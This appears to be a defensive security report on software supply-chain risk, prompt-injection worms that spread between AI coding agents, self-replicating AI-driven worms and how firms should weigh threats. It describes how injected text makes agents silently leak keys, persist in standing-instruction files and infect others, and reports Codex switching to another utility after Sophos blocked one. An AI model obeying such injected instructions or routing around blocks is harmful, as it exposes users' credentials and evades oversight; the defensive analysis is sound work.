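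The researchers could identify a motive for 92 of the 135 adoptions, and security played a part in 83. In 43 cases the project was responding to a warning from a security linter, a program that checks configuration files for risky settings. By default, one such linter, zizmor, also flags waits shorter than seven days, which probably explains much of the popularity of seven-day waits. All six later increases that the researchers saw were from three or four days to seven. The popularity of seven days is therefore little evidence that it works best, and Tanaka and colleagues state that their study does not show either three or seven days to be optimal.

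No project gave up cooldowns altogether, but a few had problems with them. Two had set a one-week cooldown on updates for Docker, a system for packaging software. Dependabot did not yet support cooldowns for Docker and stopped running, so both projects removed the setting. After adding a cooldown, a team should check that pull requests still arrive once the wait is over.

Five projects exempted particular packages from the wait. Their reasons included trust in packages from their own organisation and the need for quick fixes to security-critical libraries, such as those for cryptography.

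### When waiting is the greater risk

US federal agencies must now install some fixes within three days. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, replacing earlier rules that gave less weight to differences in risk. The directive sets deadlines by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Tenable counts 16 resulting levels of urgency.

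Federal civilian agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four criteria within three days and investigate whether someone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. They can defer less dangerous flaws. Agencies have 180 days to meet the new deadlines, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

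CISA first used the directive for the flaw in Ivanti Sentry. Ivanti said when it released the fix that it had no evidence of attacks. Mondaq reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for compromised machines, then found backdoors on many gateways. A three-day cooldown on that fix would have used up the deadline. Even installing it immediately would have been too late for some owners, which is why the directive requires an investigation as well as a patch.

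Attackers often start exploiting a flaw before the public knows about it. The security firm Mandiant found that exploitation began an average of seven days before public disclosure, as cited in *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report* (Dikbiyik, 2026). The average can fall before disclosure because some attackers use a flaw for months before anyone else finds it. It also covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority. Dikbiyik, whose company sells assessments of supplier risk, considers only 58 of the more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025 a genuine threat to corporate supply chains. CISA warns that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and its exploitation.

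Exempting security updates from the cooldown helps only with announced flaws, and many fixes are released before the announcement. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced 832 flaws in Maven, a registry of Java packages. Where every step could be dated, about 82% of the flaws were fixed in a release before they were entered in the US National Vulnerability Database. For 361 of the 832, the change that fixed the flaw carried no public sign that it concerned security. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) found that public notice of flaws in npm came about 19 days after the fix, on average.

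An update tool can't recognise such a fix, so it delays the fix as it would any routine release. A wait of three or seven days is still well short of 19, so a team that updates promptly afterwards will usually have the fix before the public notice. During the wait, the danger comes from attackers who already know about the flaw or find it by comparing the old code with the new.

Leaving updates uninstalled for months is a bigger problem than waiting a few days to install them. Hasan and colleagues found that projects with Dependabot's version updates switched on adopted a fixed release after a median of 10.4 days, against 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Projects that switch on automatic updates may be better run in other ways, so Dependabot may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is about 100 days, while a seven-day cooldown delays installation only four days longer than a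 three-day one.

### Calculating the cost of a wait

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm installs 1,000 updates a year and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. The firm would then expect 0.1 malicious installs a year. If people catch 90% of malicious releases within three days, waiting three days before installing would avoid 0.09 malicious installs a year.

Now suppose 20 of the 1,000 updates silently fix a flaw, and each unfixed flaw has a 0.1% chance per day of letting an attacker into the firm. Waiting three days on 20 fixes adds 60 days of exposure, or 0.06 expected break-ins. Overall, waiting still slightly reduces the expected number of incidents, by 0.03 a year.

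With a seven-day wait and 95% of malicious releases caught, the firm avoids 0.095 malicious installs but adds 0.14 break-ins, so it would be safer not to wait. The four extra days prevent only 0.005 more malicious installs than a three-day wait, because most of the malware has been caught by the third day, while the exposure to unfixed flaws grows by the same amount every day.

The result depends mainly on the daily chance of exploitation, and 0.1% is high. Over a year it adds up to about 31% per flaw, so a firm that installed none of the 20 fixes could expect attackers to exploit about six of the flaws. That might be realistic for flaws in an exposed gateway, but hardly for those in a typical package. The table repeats the calculation with lower daily chances and everything else unchanged.

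| Daily chance of exploitation per flaw | Incidents avoided per year, three-day wait | Incidents avoided per year, seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03 | −0.045 (the wait does harm) |
| 0.01% | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| 0.001% | 0.089 | 0.094 |

At a daily chance of 0.01%, waiting three or seven days is much better than not waiting, and the two waits are almost equally good. Which is better then depends on how many malicious releases people catch between the third day and the seventh. The 16 registry incidents in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* suggest that the extra days help more than in the example, since about 50% of the incidents clearly ended within three days and 69% within seven. With those shares and the same daily chance, a seven-day wait avoids 0.055 incidents a year and a three-day wait avoids 0.044. Sixteen famous cases are too few to establish which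 wait is better, but they show that the answer can easily change with the share of releases caught by each day.

The calculation also treats a malicious install and a break-in through an old flaw as equally harmful. The malicious install could be worse, because a malicious package on a developer's machine may steal every credential stored there. If it does twice the damage of a break-in, a seven-day wait beats no wait even at the 0.1% chance, though a three-day wait is still better than either.

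These results support different waits for different parts of a system. A server that accepts connections from the internet is relatively likely to be attacked through an unfixed flaw, so its wait should be short. A build tool or machine-learning library on a developer's laptop is harder to reach from outside but often runs alongside valuable credentials, so a week is reasonable. A team that has not sorted its packages this way can reasonably start with the three-day default.

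When a fix is urgent, the team should exempt that one release and leave the cooldown on for everything else. It should take the version number from the publisher's advisory, check the signature, and pin the release by hash. Turning off the cooldown for the whole project would also let in every other release published that week.

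## Limiting what malware can do through an AI agent

Some malware will get past the checks and the waiting period. The malicious TanStack packages had genuine signatures, and an attacker can keep code dormant until the waiting period ends. The harm then depends on what the malware can reach, which may include the agent's files, credentials and network connection, and the other agents that read its messages.

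### A worm aimed at coding assistants

In February 2026 the security firm Socket described a worm that was spread through 19 npm packages and used the name SANDWORM_MODE in its code. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* reports that the packages imitated popular tools, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, and still worked as users expected. When a developer's program loaded one, the worm collected passwords and access tokens and sent off any cryptocurrency keys within seconds. It then waited 48 to 96 hours before doing more on a developer's own machine, but continued immediately on a build server, which may exist for only a few minutes.

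The worm then searched password managers and private notes, and it used the stolen tokens to add itself to the victim's packages and repositories. It also set up a rogue MCP server and registered it in the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and other coding assistants. According to CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), the server prompted the assistant to read access keys and pass them on without alerting the user. The worm could probably have read most of those files itself, but theft through the assistant looks more like ordinary work. The server was in its own hidden folder, so deleting the package would not have removed it.

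Socket, quoted by SecurityWeek, thinks the attackers delayed the more noticeable steps to get past short tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. CrowdStrike adds that a security tool may have discarded its record of the installation by the time the delayed steps begin.

The code also included a function to destroy the user's files if the worm could neither spread nor send out data. CrowdStrike describes this function as if it were active, but SecurityWeek reports that it was inactive. A later version could activate it, so a team that plans to cut off an infected machine's network access needs backups that the machine cannot reach.

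### Why harmful and harmless activity look alike

CrowdStrike, which sells software that monitors company computers for attacks, tried to write detection rules for this worm. Of the 14 behaviours it examined, nine gave some signal, and only two were clear enough to alert customers. The successful rules matched narrow combinations, such as a particular kind of program accessing a file that few legitimate programs use. CrowdStrike abandoned several others because developers' ordinary tools leave the same traces. Release systems publish packages and push changes all day, cleanup scripts delete files, and development tools check which AI services are running.

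Harmless agents also trigger security rules meant for attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers seven days of Windows data from June 2026. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the blocks on agent activity, measured by the number of machines affected. In one case, an agent used a browser-automation skill that decrypted saved browser data. Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless. In another, OpenAI's Codex was trying to download Python from its official site. When Sophos blocked the Windows utility it was using, Codex switched to another that attackers also favour.

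A week of one vendor's data can't show how common such cases are. *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports a larger count, in which CrowdStrike's analysts in early 2026 recorded leads triggered by agents at 2.5 times the rate of leads triggered by people. A lead is only a reason to investigate, so this is better evidence of the analysts' workload than of harm.

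Permissions limit what malware can do through an agent without anyone having to determine whether a program is malicious. An agent with no access to the publishing key cannot leak it, whether its instructions came from a developer or a worm.

### How text spreads from agent to agent

A worm that targets agents does not need code. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, summarises two early demonstrations. In Morris II (2024), researchers planted a prompt in an email, and each assistant that retrieved the email leaked data and forwarded the prompt to the next. In Prompt Infection, agents inside one system passed a prompt to each other in their messages. Neither infection survived a restart.

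*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that infects OpenClaw agents. These agents keep their standing instructions in text files that they can edit and that the software loads at the start of every session. The attack got an agent to add the worm's instructions to such a file. The agent then followed them each time a session started and passed them on in shared channels.

The researchers ran 2,250 trials on five language models. The text reached the agent through a web page, a skill or a direct message, and contained instructions for one of three harmful actions. A trial counted as a success only if the instructions stayed in the file, the action ran after a restart, and the agent passed the text on. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through skills succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55%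 for direct messages and 51% for web pages. With Kimi-K2.5, the success rate rose from 22% on the first attempt to 40% after up to three.

In a separate test of 90 infections, no agent removed the instructions over five restarts. Infections passed through direct messages spread about three steps on average, less far than those passed through web pages or skills, because each agent reworded the text and weakened it.

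The conditions favoured the attacker. The agents ran with default settings on a private network, where no people were watching and no other messages competed for attention. Zhang and colleagues expect the spread to be slower in practice.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three agent frameworks, which they do not name because the makers are still fixing them. The agent wrote the worm's text into a file of scheduled tasks. At the next scheduled run, it read the file and posted the text to a shared channel without any human action. The infection travelled three steps within each framework and also crossed from one framework to another. Zha and Wang report that two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but they do not give the number of trials. Their work is good evidence that such chains are possible, though not a reliable measure of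 how often they would succeed.

Malware can work through an agent that saves untrusted text to lasting storage, reads it back later, and then uses its permissions to act on it. Preventing any one of these three steps is enough to stop the attack.

### Restricting tools, files and network access

Least privilege means giving an agent only the powers that its task requires. Zha and Wang tested this against a worm by changing one framework's permission settings. With messaging switched off, an agent could still be infected but could not infect others, while switching off file writing let the worm spread but kept it from lasting. Switching off both stopped the worm, but also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. A team can often preserve more of that work by splitting the job between agents so that none can both read the web and publish.

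Someone still has to write the agent's permissions, and leaving this to the model works badly. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model writes a policy for each request, on 15 freely available models, most of them small. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. Attacks succeeded in 676 of 13,935 trials, compared with 2,322 with no defence, so some policies were still too loose. Others were too strict, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%.

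CapLite uses ordinary code to decide whether an agent may take an action. It allows the action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target. No attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. For an agent that repeats a few known jobs, a person can probably write a policy that blocks fewer ordinary tasks than CapLite does.

Isolated execution confines the agent's actions to an environment that the team can discard. Using four models, Zhang and colleagues compared it with a simpler control, a short list of permitted commands.

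| Stage of the attack | No added control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions stay in the agent's files | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful action runs | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the instructions on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting commands stopped the harmful action but barely affected the spread, because OpenClaw agents edit files through a separate tool that the restriction does not cover. Infected agents therefore kept infecting others without doing visible harm. The sandbox reduced measured spread to zero because it discarded the altered file at the end of the session. It would also discard changes the owner wanted, so a team needs an approved way to keep those. The researchers measured spread in a fresh conversation, so an agent might still repeat the text within the session in which it read it.

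Few OpenClaw owners seem to restrict the commands their agent can run or switch on its sandbox. In 82 configuration files on GitHub, Zhang and colleagues found three that restricted commands and none that switched on the sandbox, although 51 required a login. People who publish their configuration may be less careful than others, so the rates among all owners could be higher.

Blocking outbound traffic limits what malware can send home, but blocking a list of bad addresses is not enough. SANDWORM_MODE, for example, sent data to the attackers' server, copied it to private GitHub repositories, and could fall back on hiding it in DNS queries, the lookups that turn site names into addresses. A coding agent usually needs GitHub, so the firm has to restrict the agent to the firm's own repositories and also control DNS lookups. Reading a page can also leak data, because the requested address may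 contain it. When Xu and colleagues planted instructions to fetch an attacker's address, undefended agents obeyed in 85 of 168 trials. With CapLite, which checks the destination of every read, none of the 168 attacks got through. However, someone must approve each new site, so CapLite is poorly suited to an agent that researches the open web.

Short-lived credentials limit how long malware can use what it steals. A token that expires in an hour would have been useless to SANDWORM_MODE after its two-day wait. The short lifetime would not have helped on a build server, where the worm acted immediately, and the TanStack attackers used a temporary token before it expired. Narrow scope therefore matters as much as a short lifetime, because a token that opens only one repository limits the damage while it is still valid. The firm has to run a service that issues the tokens, and long tasks may fail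 when one expires.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, counters prompt injection by separating the user's instructions from text that strangers wrote. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with a task like finding Bob's email address in a chat channel and sending him a message about a meeting.

A planning model receives the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls a second, quarantined model to extract the address. The quarantined model reads the chat but has no tools. The interpreter stores its answer as a value that the planning model never receives.

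A chat message telling all assistants to forward the company's files may well fool the quarantined model. But the model can only return a value, and the program contains no step for forwarding files. An attacker could still get the model to return the wrong address for Bob, so the interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call. For example, a policy could block messages to any address taken from a public channel.

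The labels are necessary. In one group of tests from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 injections got through CaMeL with its policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

How well agents work under CaMeL depends heavily on the model. In Xu and colleagues' trials, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against it, but the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 59.4% without a defence. They also used more than three times as much text per task. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of trials produced no program that would run, and with the worst model 68% did not. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5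 and Claude Fable 5. A team using CaMeL must also document the form of every tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any.

CaMeL protects one agent, but its protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a second agent for job applicants' details and a third to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL without extra policies. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator never obeyed the instruction, but included the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned the email to the outsider.

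The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 12.9% is an average over models that differed widely, with attacks succeeding in 36.1% of trials against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attacks adapted to it. Training models to resist injection is a separate defence from multi-CaMeL.

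### Protecting memory and standing instructions

The easiest protection is to tell an agent not to change its own instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested warnings published by OpenClaw users, and the strictest ones cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. They found that an infected agent often read the warning and the worm's instructions in the same file, gave them equal weight, and followed whichever was more specific. The software around the model therefore has to enforce the rule.

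One way to limit the damage is to require a person's approval for lasting changes, such as edits to standing instructions, new MCP servers and new scheduled tasks. SANDWORM_MODE's rogue server would have needed approval, provided the worm could not edit the settings file directly. Approvals take time, and people tire of them. One OpenClaw user, who complained that approvals took 20 to 30 minutes a day, went back to an older version. Another permanently approved one harmless command and found that this had approved every command. Asking only about lasting changes should keep the number of requests low. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check an agent's plan before it runs and reject it if it includes a sensitive action without an approval step.

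Simply allowing or blocking writes is not enough for memory, because agents write to it constantly. Zha and Wang propose keeping two stores, one for candidate entries and one for trusted memory. Summaries, tool outputs and outside text go into the candidate store, which the agent does not load automatically. The software moves an entry into trusted memory only if it has a permitted form, source, scope and expiry date. A delivery address could qualify, but an instruction such as "always run this command first" could not. Each file also keeps a label recording whether untrusted text has influenced it, which will help anyone who later has to clean an infected memory.

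Zha and Wang's design also seals the agent's core instructions while it runs. After the agent reads anything untrusted, it cannot send messages, run commands or write to trusted memory until someone resets it or an outside check clears the text. They prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules. The proof assumes that the software detects every risky read and action, that labels are never lost, that the system starts clean, and that the model cannot clear its own labels. In tests on one framework, the design stopped every attack they had demonstrated. They don't report how much it reduces the agent's usefulness. The reduction could be large, since an agent that reads email would be barred from these actions much of the time.

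### How far an infection spreads

Even imperfect controls can stop an outbreak if they bring the number of new infections per infected agent below one. Suppose each infected agent contacts 20 others and 10% of them accept the malicious text. Each infected agent then infects two more, so a single infected agent leads to 2 new infections in the first round, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and 1,024 in the tenth.

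If controls cut acceptance to 4%, each agent infects 0.8 others on average. The expected total is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. The threshold is 5% acceptance, where each agent infects one other on average. Just below it, outbreaks end but can be large, averaging 50 agents at 4.9%. Cutting contacts has the same effect, so an agent that reached only eight others at the original 10% acceptance would also infect 0.8 on average.

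Zhang and colleagues make a similar estimate with five contacts per round. They multiply five by the worm's overall success rate, which gives 2 new infections per agent for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. However, that rate includes only agents that both pass the text on and carry out the harmful action. With commands restricted, the rate would be zero and the formula would predict no spread, although 70% of the agents in the test still passed the text on. At five contacts each, that is 3.5 new infections per agent. Estimates of spread should include every agent that passes the text on, whether or not it carries out the harmful action.

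The simple model treats all agents and contacts as alike. But a coordinating agent or a busy shared channel may reach hundreds of others, and a few such hubs can sustain an outbreak that should die out based on the average. The model also leaves out repeated attempts, which raised success for every AI model Zhang and colleagues tested, and it assumes that the text stays equally persuasive as agents reword it. On the other hand, growth slows as more contacts are already infected and as owners clean up some agents, though the text may infect those agents again.

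Outbreaks also vary widely around the average of five. With 20 contacts, each with a 4% chance of infection, about 44% of outbreaks would end with the first agent, while a few would grow much larger than five. The average also assumes one starting infection. If 100 agents read the same poisoned web page, the expected total is about 500, as long as the outbreaks do not overlap.

### Attacks that nobody has seen before

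A scanner with a list of known attacks can catch a new one only if it recognises something about it. Hermes Agent, a rival to OpenClaw, checks new skills against more than 65 rules, and it blocked Zhang and colleagues' original skills every time. When they reworded the skills without changing what they did, the scanner found nothing wrong, and the worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. Sandboxes that discard file changes, missing permissions and expired tokens work equally well against both versions, so they don't need updating when the wording changes.

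These defences do not help when an attacker can do harm through actions the agent is allowed to take. CapLite checks who receives a message but not its content, so an attacker could still plant a false figure in a report to the right person. Separating instructions from data also fails if the user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains, because the document's text then becomes the instruction. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent defences failed on much the same few cases, and treats these as a limit of the approach.

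The small firm's coding agent uses a cloud password to deploy websites, so malware that controls the agent can deploy one too, however well the firm isolates everything else. The firm could instead let the agent prepare each deployment and have a separate program, which reads no outside text, publish it after a person reviews the changes. The review would delay every release, and the safeguard would still fail if the person approved the changes without reading them.

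## Deciding whether a reported threat calls for a change

If a firm adds a safeguard after every alarming report, its agent will soon be able to do little work, but if it ignores reports until it is attacked, it will learn only from its own losses. The firm can more easily make the right decision about a report if it takes the same steps each time. It should find the report's original source, judge how strong the evidence is, and check whether its own systems meet the conditions the attack needs. It should then weigh the drawbacks of a response against the loss it would prevent, and record the decision with a date for reviewing it.

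The original source matters because news coverage can make one finding look like several. In November 2026, Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* and Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* described the same attack system. Both articles rely on one Google report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Agreement between antivirus products can mislead in the same way, because vendors copy one another's verdicts.

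### Matching the response to the evidence

| Evidence | Usual response | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that outsiders cannot check | Watch | Records the claim and sets a date to look again |
| A laboratory demonstration | Test | Finds out whether the attack's conditions hold in its own systems |
| One confirmed attack | Temporary block | Closes the route the attackers used, until a set date |
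| Repeated attacks | Lasting change where the firm is exposed | Alters its permanent settings and tracks what this costs |
| Attacks on systems like its own | Lasting change at once | Also searches for signs that attackers are already inside |

The table ranks how likely an attack is to work against the firm, not how much damage it would do. Even repeated attacks call for no response if they depend on software the firm doesn't use. But a step that takes little effort and is easy to undo needs less evidence than the table indicates.

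The worm SANDWORM_MODE targets coding assistants, so for any firm that uses them, it belongs in the last row and justifies a permanent rule requiring approval for new MCP servers. Most reports are harder to place in the table than this one.

### PromptLock

On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, a freely available OpenAI model, to write new scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files.

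The announcement also described PromptLock as a proof of concept. ESET had not seen it in any attack, and its function for destroying files appeared unfinished. The samples came from VirusTotal, a Google site that scans suspicious files. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that researchers at New York University had uploaded them and that the "ransomware" was their own prototype. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program won't work outside a laboratory.

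Anyone who read past the headline could have classed PromptLock as a demonstration on the first day. The right response was for a firm to test whether its monitoring detects a program that encrypts many files in quick succession, whether a person or a model wrote the program's scripts. ESET also published the hashes of its samples. Blocking those files takes almost no effort, so a firm could do it without waiting for better evidence, although a rebuilt version would have a different hash and get through.

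PromptLock turned out to be a prototype, but criminals could still use the same idea. Ten weeks after the announcement, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described attackers using AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that change their behaviour while running. A firm that had closed the matter in September would have missed this, so even a decision just to monitor a threat needs a review date.

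### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from MIT's business school, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The figure came from 2,811 recorded attacks, of which Siegel and colleagues attributed 2,272 to groups that use AI.

The 2,272 attacks are the total for eight groups labelled as AI users, but the researchers did not show that AI played a part in each attack. The number therefore depends heavily on a few labels. LockBit alone accounts for 815 attacks, and if it is not counted as an AI user, the share falls from 81% to 52%.

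The support for the labels is also thin. For LockBit and three other groups, which together account for 1,707 attacks, the list of groups cites CISA advisories. Gooding (2025), writing for the security firm Socket, notes that none of the CISA advisories the paper cites mention AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the citation is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to begin AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period studied. The paper also gives the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security vendor.

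The claim had spread by the time critics examined it. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks. Techzine reports that MIT Sloan later removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

A firm that read the paper before its withdrawal had no reason to do more than watch. The paper's percentage doesn't identify a method of attack, so nobody could say which new rule would stop the attacks. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to break-ins, was one of the main critics. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that the usual causes are stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of the network. A firm has good reason to fix those whether or not the attackers use AI. Beaumont also said that AI ransomware does not exist, but the withdrawal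 doesn't show that. The count was faulty, so the true share is unknown and could be small but above zero.

### A worm built on open-weight models

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that runs on an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so no company can cut off an attacker who uses it. The worm examines each machine for a weakness and writes an attack to exploit it. If the attack succeeds, the worm installs a copy of itself. On a machine with a suitable graphics processor (GPU), it can also install the model and use the victim's hardware to plan further attacks.

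The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Only 44% of individual takeover attempts succeeded. The others usually failed because the model wrote faulty code, but other copies of the worm tried again.

The worm could also exploit flaws published after its model's training data ended. Three machines had such flaws, published in April and May 2026. Given public advisories about them, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It did not discover these flaws, but a worm that can read each new advisory does not need its author to add new attacks.

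The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or a tool that watches for suspicious behaviour. Guan and colleagues also wrote special tools for the copying step, which the model had often got wrong on its own. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs, although in a separate test, installing it on captured hardware worked in about 69% of 32 attempts. However, they deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, so a criminal version might be harder to notice.

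A second team, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), got a similar result with a different design. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they had agents break into vulnerable web applications and install a copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough for one GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts. The first result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one test network, but the evidence still comes from the laboratory.

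The small firm should therefore check whether its own network meets the conditions the worm needs. It already runs an open model, so it may own the kind of GPU server that the worm would use. From the agent's machine, someone can check which other machines are reachable, whether any accept default or reused passwords, and whether the security software reacts to a harmless scan. If every machine in the office can reach the GPU server, the firm should restrict access permanently, even without a confirmed AI worm, because the restriction would also stop many ordinary attacks.

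Home devices are a less pressing concern. In October 2026, Anthropic published research on whether a worm could spread across cheap gadgets such as TV boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* identifies model size as the crucial limit. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, copied files and set up a smaller model on all eight emulated devices in four of five trials, through a port the researchers had left open. But GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices and ran on a separate server, and no other open-weight model the researchers tested completed the sequence without its help. An academic quoted in AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) cautioned that nobody had independently verified the work.

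### An exploit that criminals probably built with AI

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before a fix exists. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a criminal group with a working zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source system administration tool, which Google did not name. The attacker still needed a valid username and password.

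Google had high confidence that AI had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The script was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score, both typical of a language model's output. These details are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google supported the second claim by arguing that the flaw was the kind of logic error that language models find more easily than traditional scanners do.

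The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use. The report therefore shows real intent and a working tool, which is more than a laboratory demonstration, but it does not confirm a successful attack.

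A firm with an administration tool of this kind had reason to block access to it from the internet until the latest fixes were installed. A temporary block causes little disruption, and because the report didn't name the product, there was reason to block every such tool. Whether AI wrote the exploit doesn't affect that decision. It matters more for planning, because these emergencies would become more common if AI made exploits easier to produce.

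### What KEV, EPSS and ATLAS measure

A listing in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is strong evidence that attackers have already exploited a software flaw, but an unlisted flaw isn't necessarily safe. CISA added the Ivanti Sentry flaw only after researchers had seen widespread attempts to exploit it. The catalog can also help in judging a new flaw because it shows the product's history. Mondaq reports that CISA had previously tracked 35 exploited flaws in Ivanti's products, 12 of which ransomware groups had used, so an Ivanti customer has reason to act on the next one before CISA lists it.

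The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates, for each published flaw, the probability that someone will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. A score of 0.10 means a 10% chance of an attempt anywhere. The score doesn't measure a particular firm's chance of being a victim or how much harm an attack would do.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods for attacking AI systems, such as poisoning and prompt injection, and includes case studies. Some are real attacks and others are exercises by researchers, so a firm has to read each case to know how strong the evidence is. ATLAS doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, so it works best as a checklist for finding methods a firm hasn't defended against.

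A wholly new attack will be missing from KEV, EPSS and ATLAS. KEV and EPSS cover only flaws with a CVE number, a public identifier assigned after someone has found and reported the flaw. The flaw in Google's report could not have had a useful entry in either while only the criminals knew about it. Many weaknesses never get a number because they are reused passwords or configuration mistakes in one firm's systems. Guan and colleagues' worm exploited weaknesses of this general kind about as successfully as numbered flaws, with success rates of 55% and 52% respectively. ATLAS can list a new method only after somebody has described it, although a new attack may well combine methods it already lists.

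### Calculating whether a new rule is worth it

Suppose the small firm is considering a rule that flags unusual network connections by its coding agent. The figures here are illustrative. The firm estimates a 2% chance each quarter of an attack that would cost $500,000, and expects the rule to halve that chance.

Without the rule, the firm has a 2% chance each quarter of losing $500,000, which is an expected loss of $10,000. The rule halves that chance, so it saves an expected $5,000 a quarter. It also produces 50 extra false alarms a day, each costing $2 in staff time, which adds up to 50 × $2 × 90 = $9,000 over 90 days. The rule costs $4,000 more than it saves, so the firm should reject it or find a cheaper version.

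At a 4% chance of attack, the rule saves an expected $10,000 and still costs $9,000, so it is worth adopting. It breaks even at 3.6%, where half the expected loss equals the cost of the alarms. Since the chance of an attack is the least certain number here, it is easier to judge whether the evidence supports a chance above 3.6% than to defend an exact estimate. A narrower rule could be worth adopting even at the original 2%. If it produced 20 false alarms a day, it would cost $3,600 a quarter, which is less than the $4,000 it would save by preventing only 40% of the expected loss.

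By the same arithmetic, a temporary block needs less evidence than a lasting rule. Two weeks of false alarms cost $1,400, and the block is worth that cost if the chance of an attack during those two weeks is above 0.56%. At 2% a quarter, the chance in an average two weeks is about 0.31%. A confirmed attack on similar software could easily raise the risk that much for a short time, even if the firm has no reason to think it will stay high.

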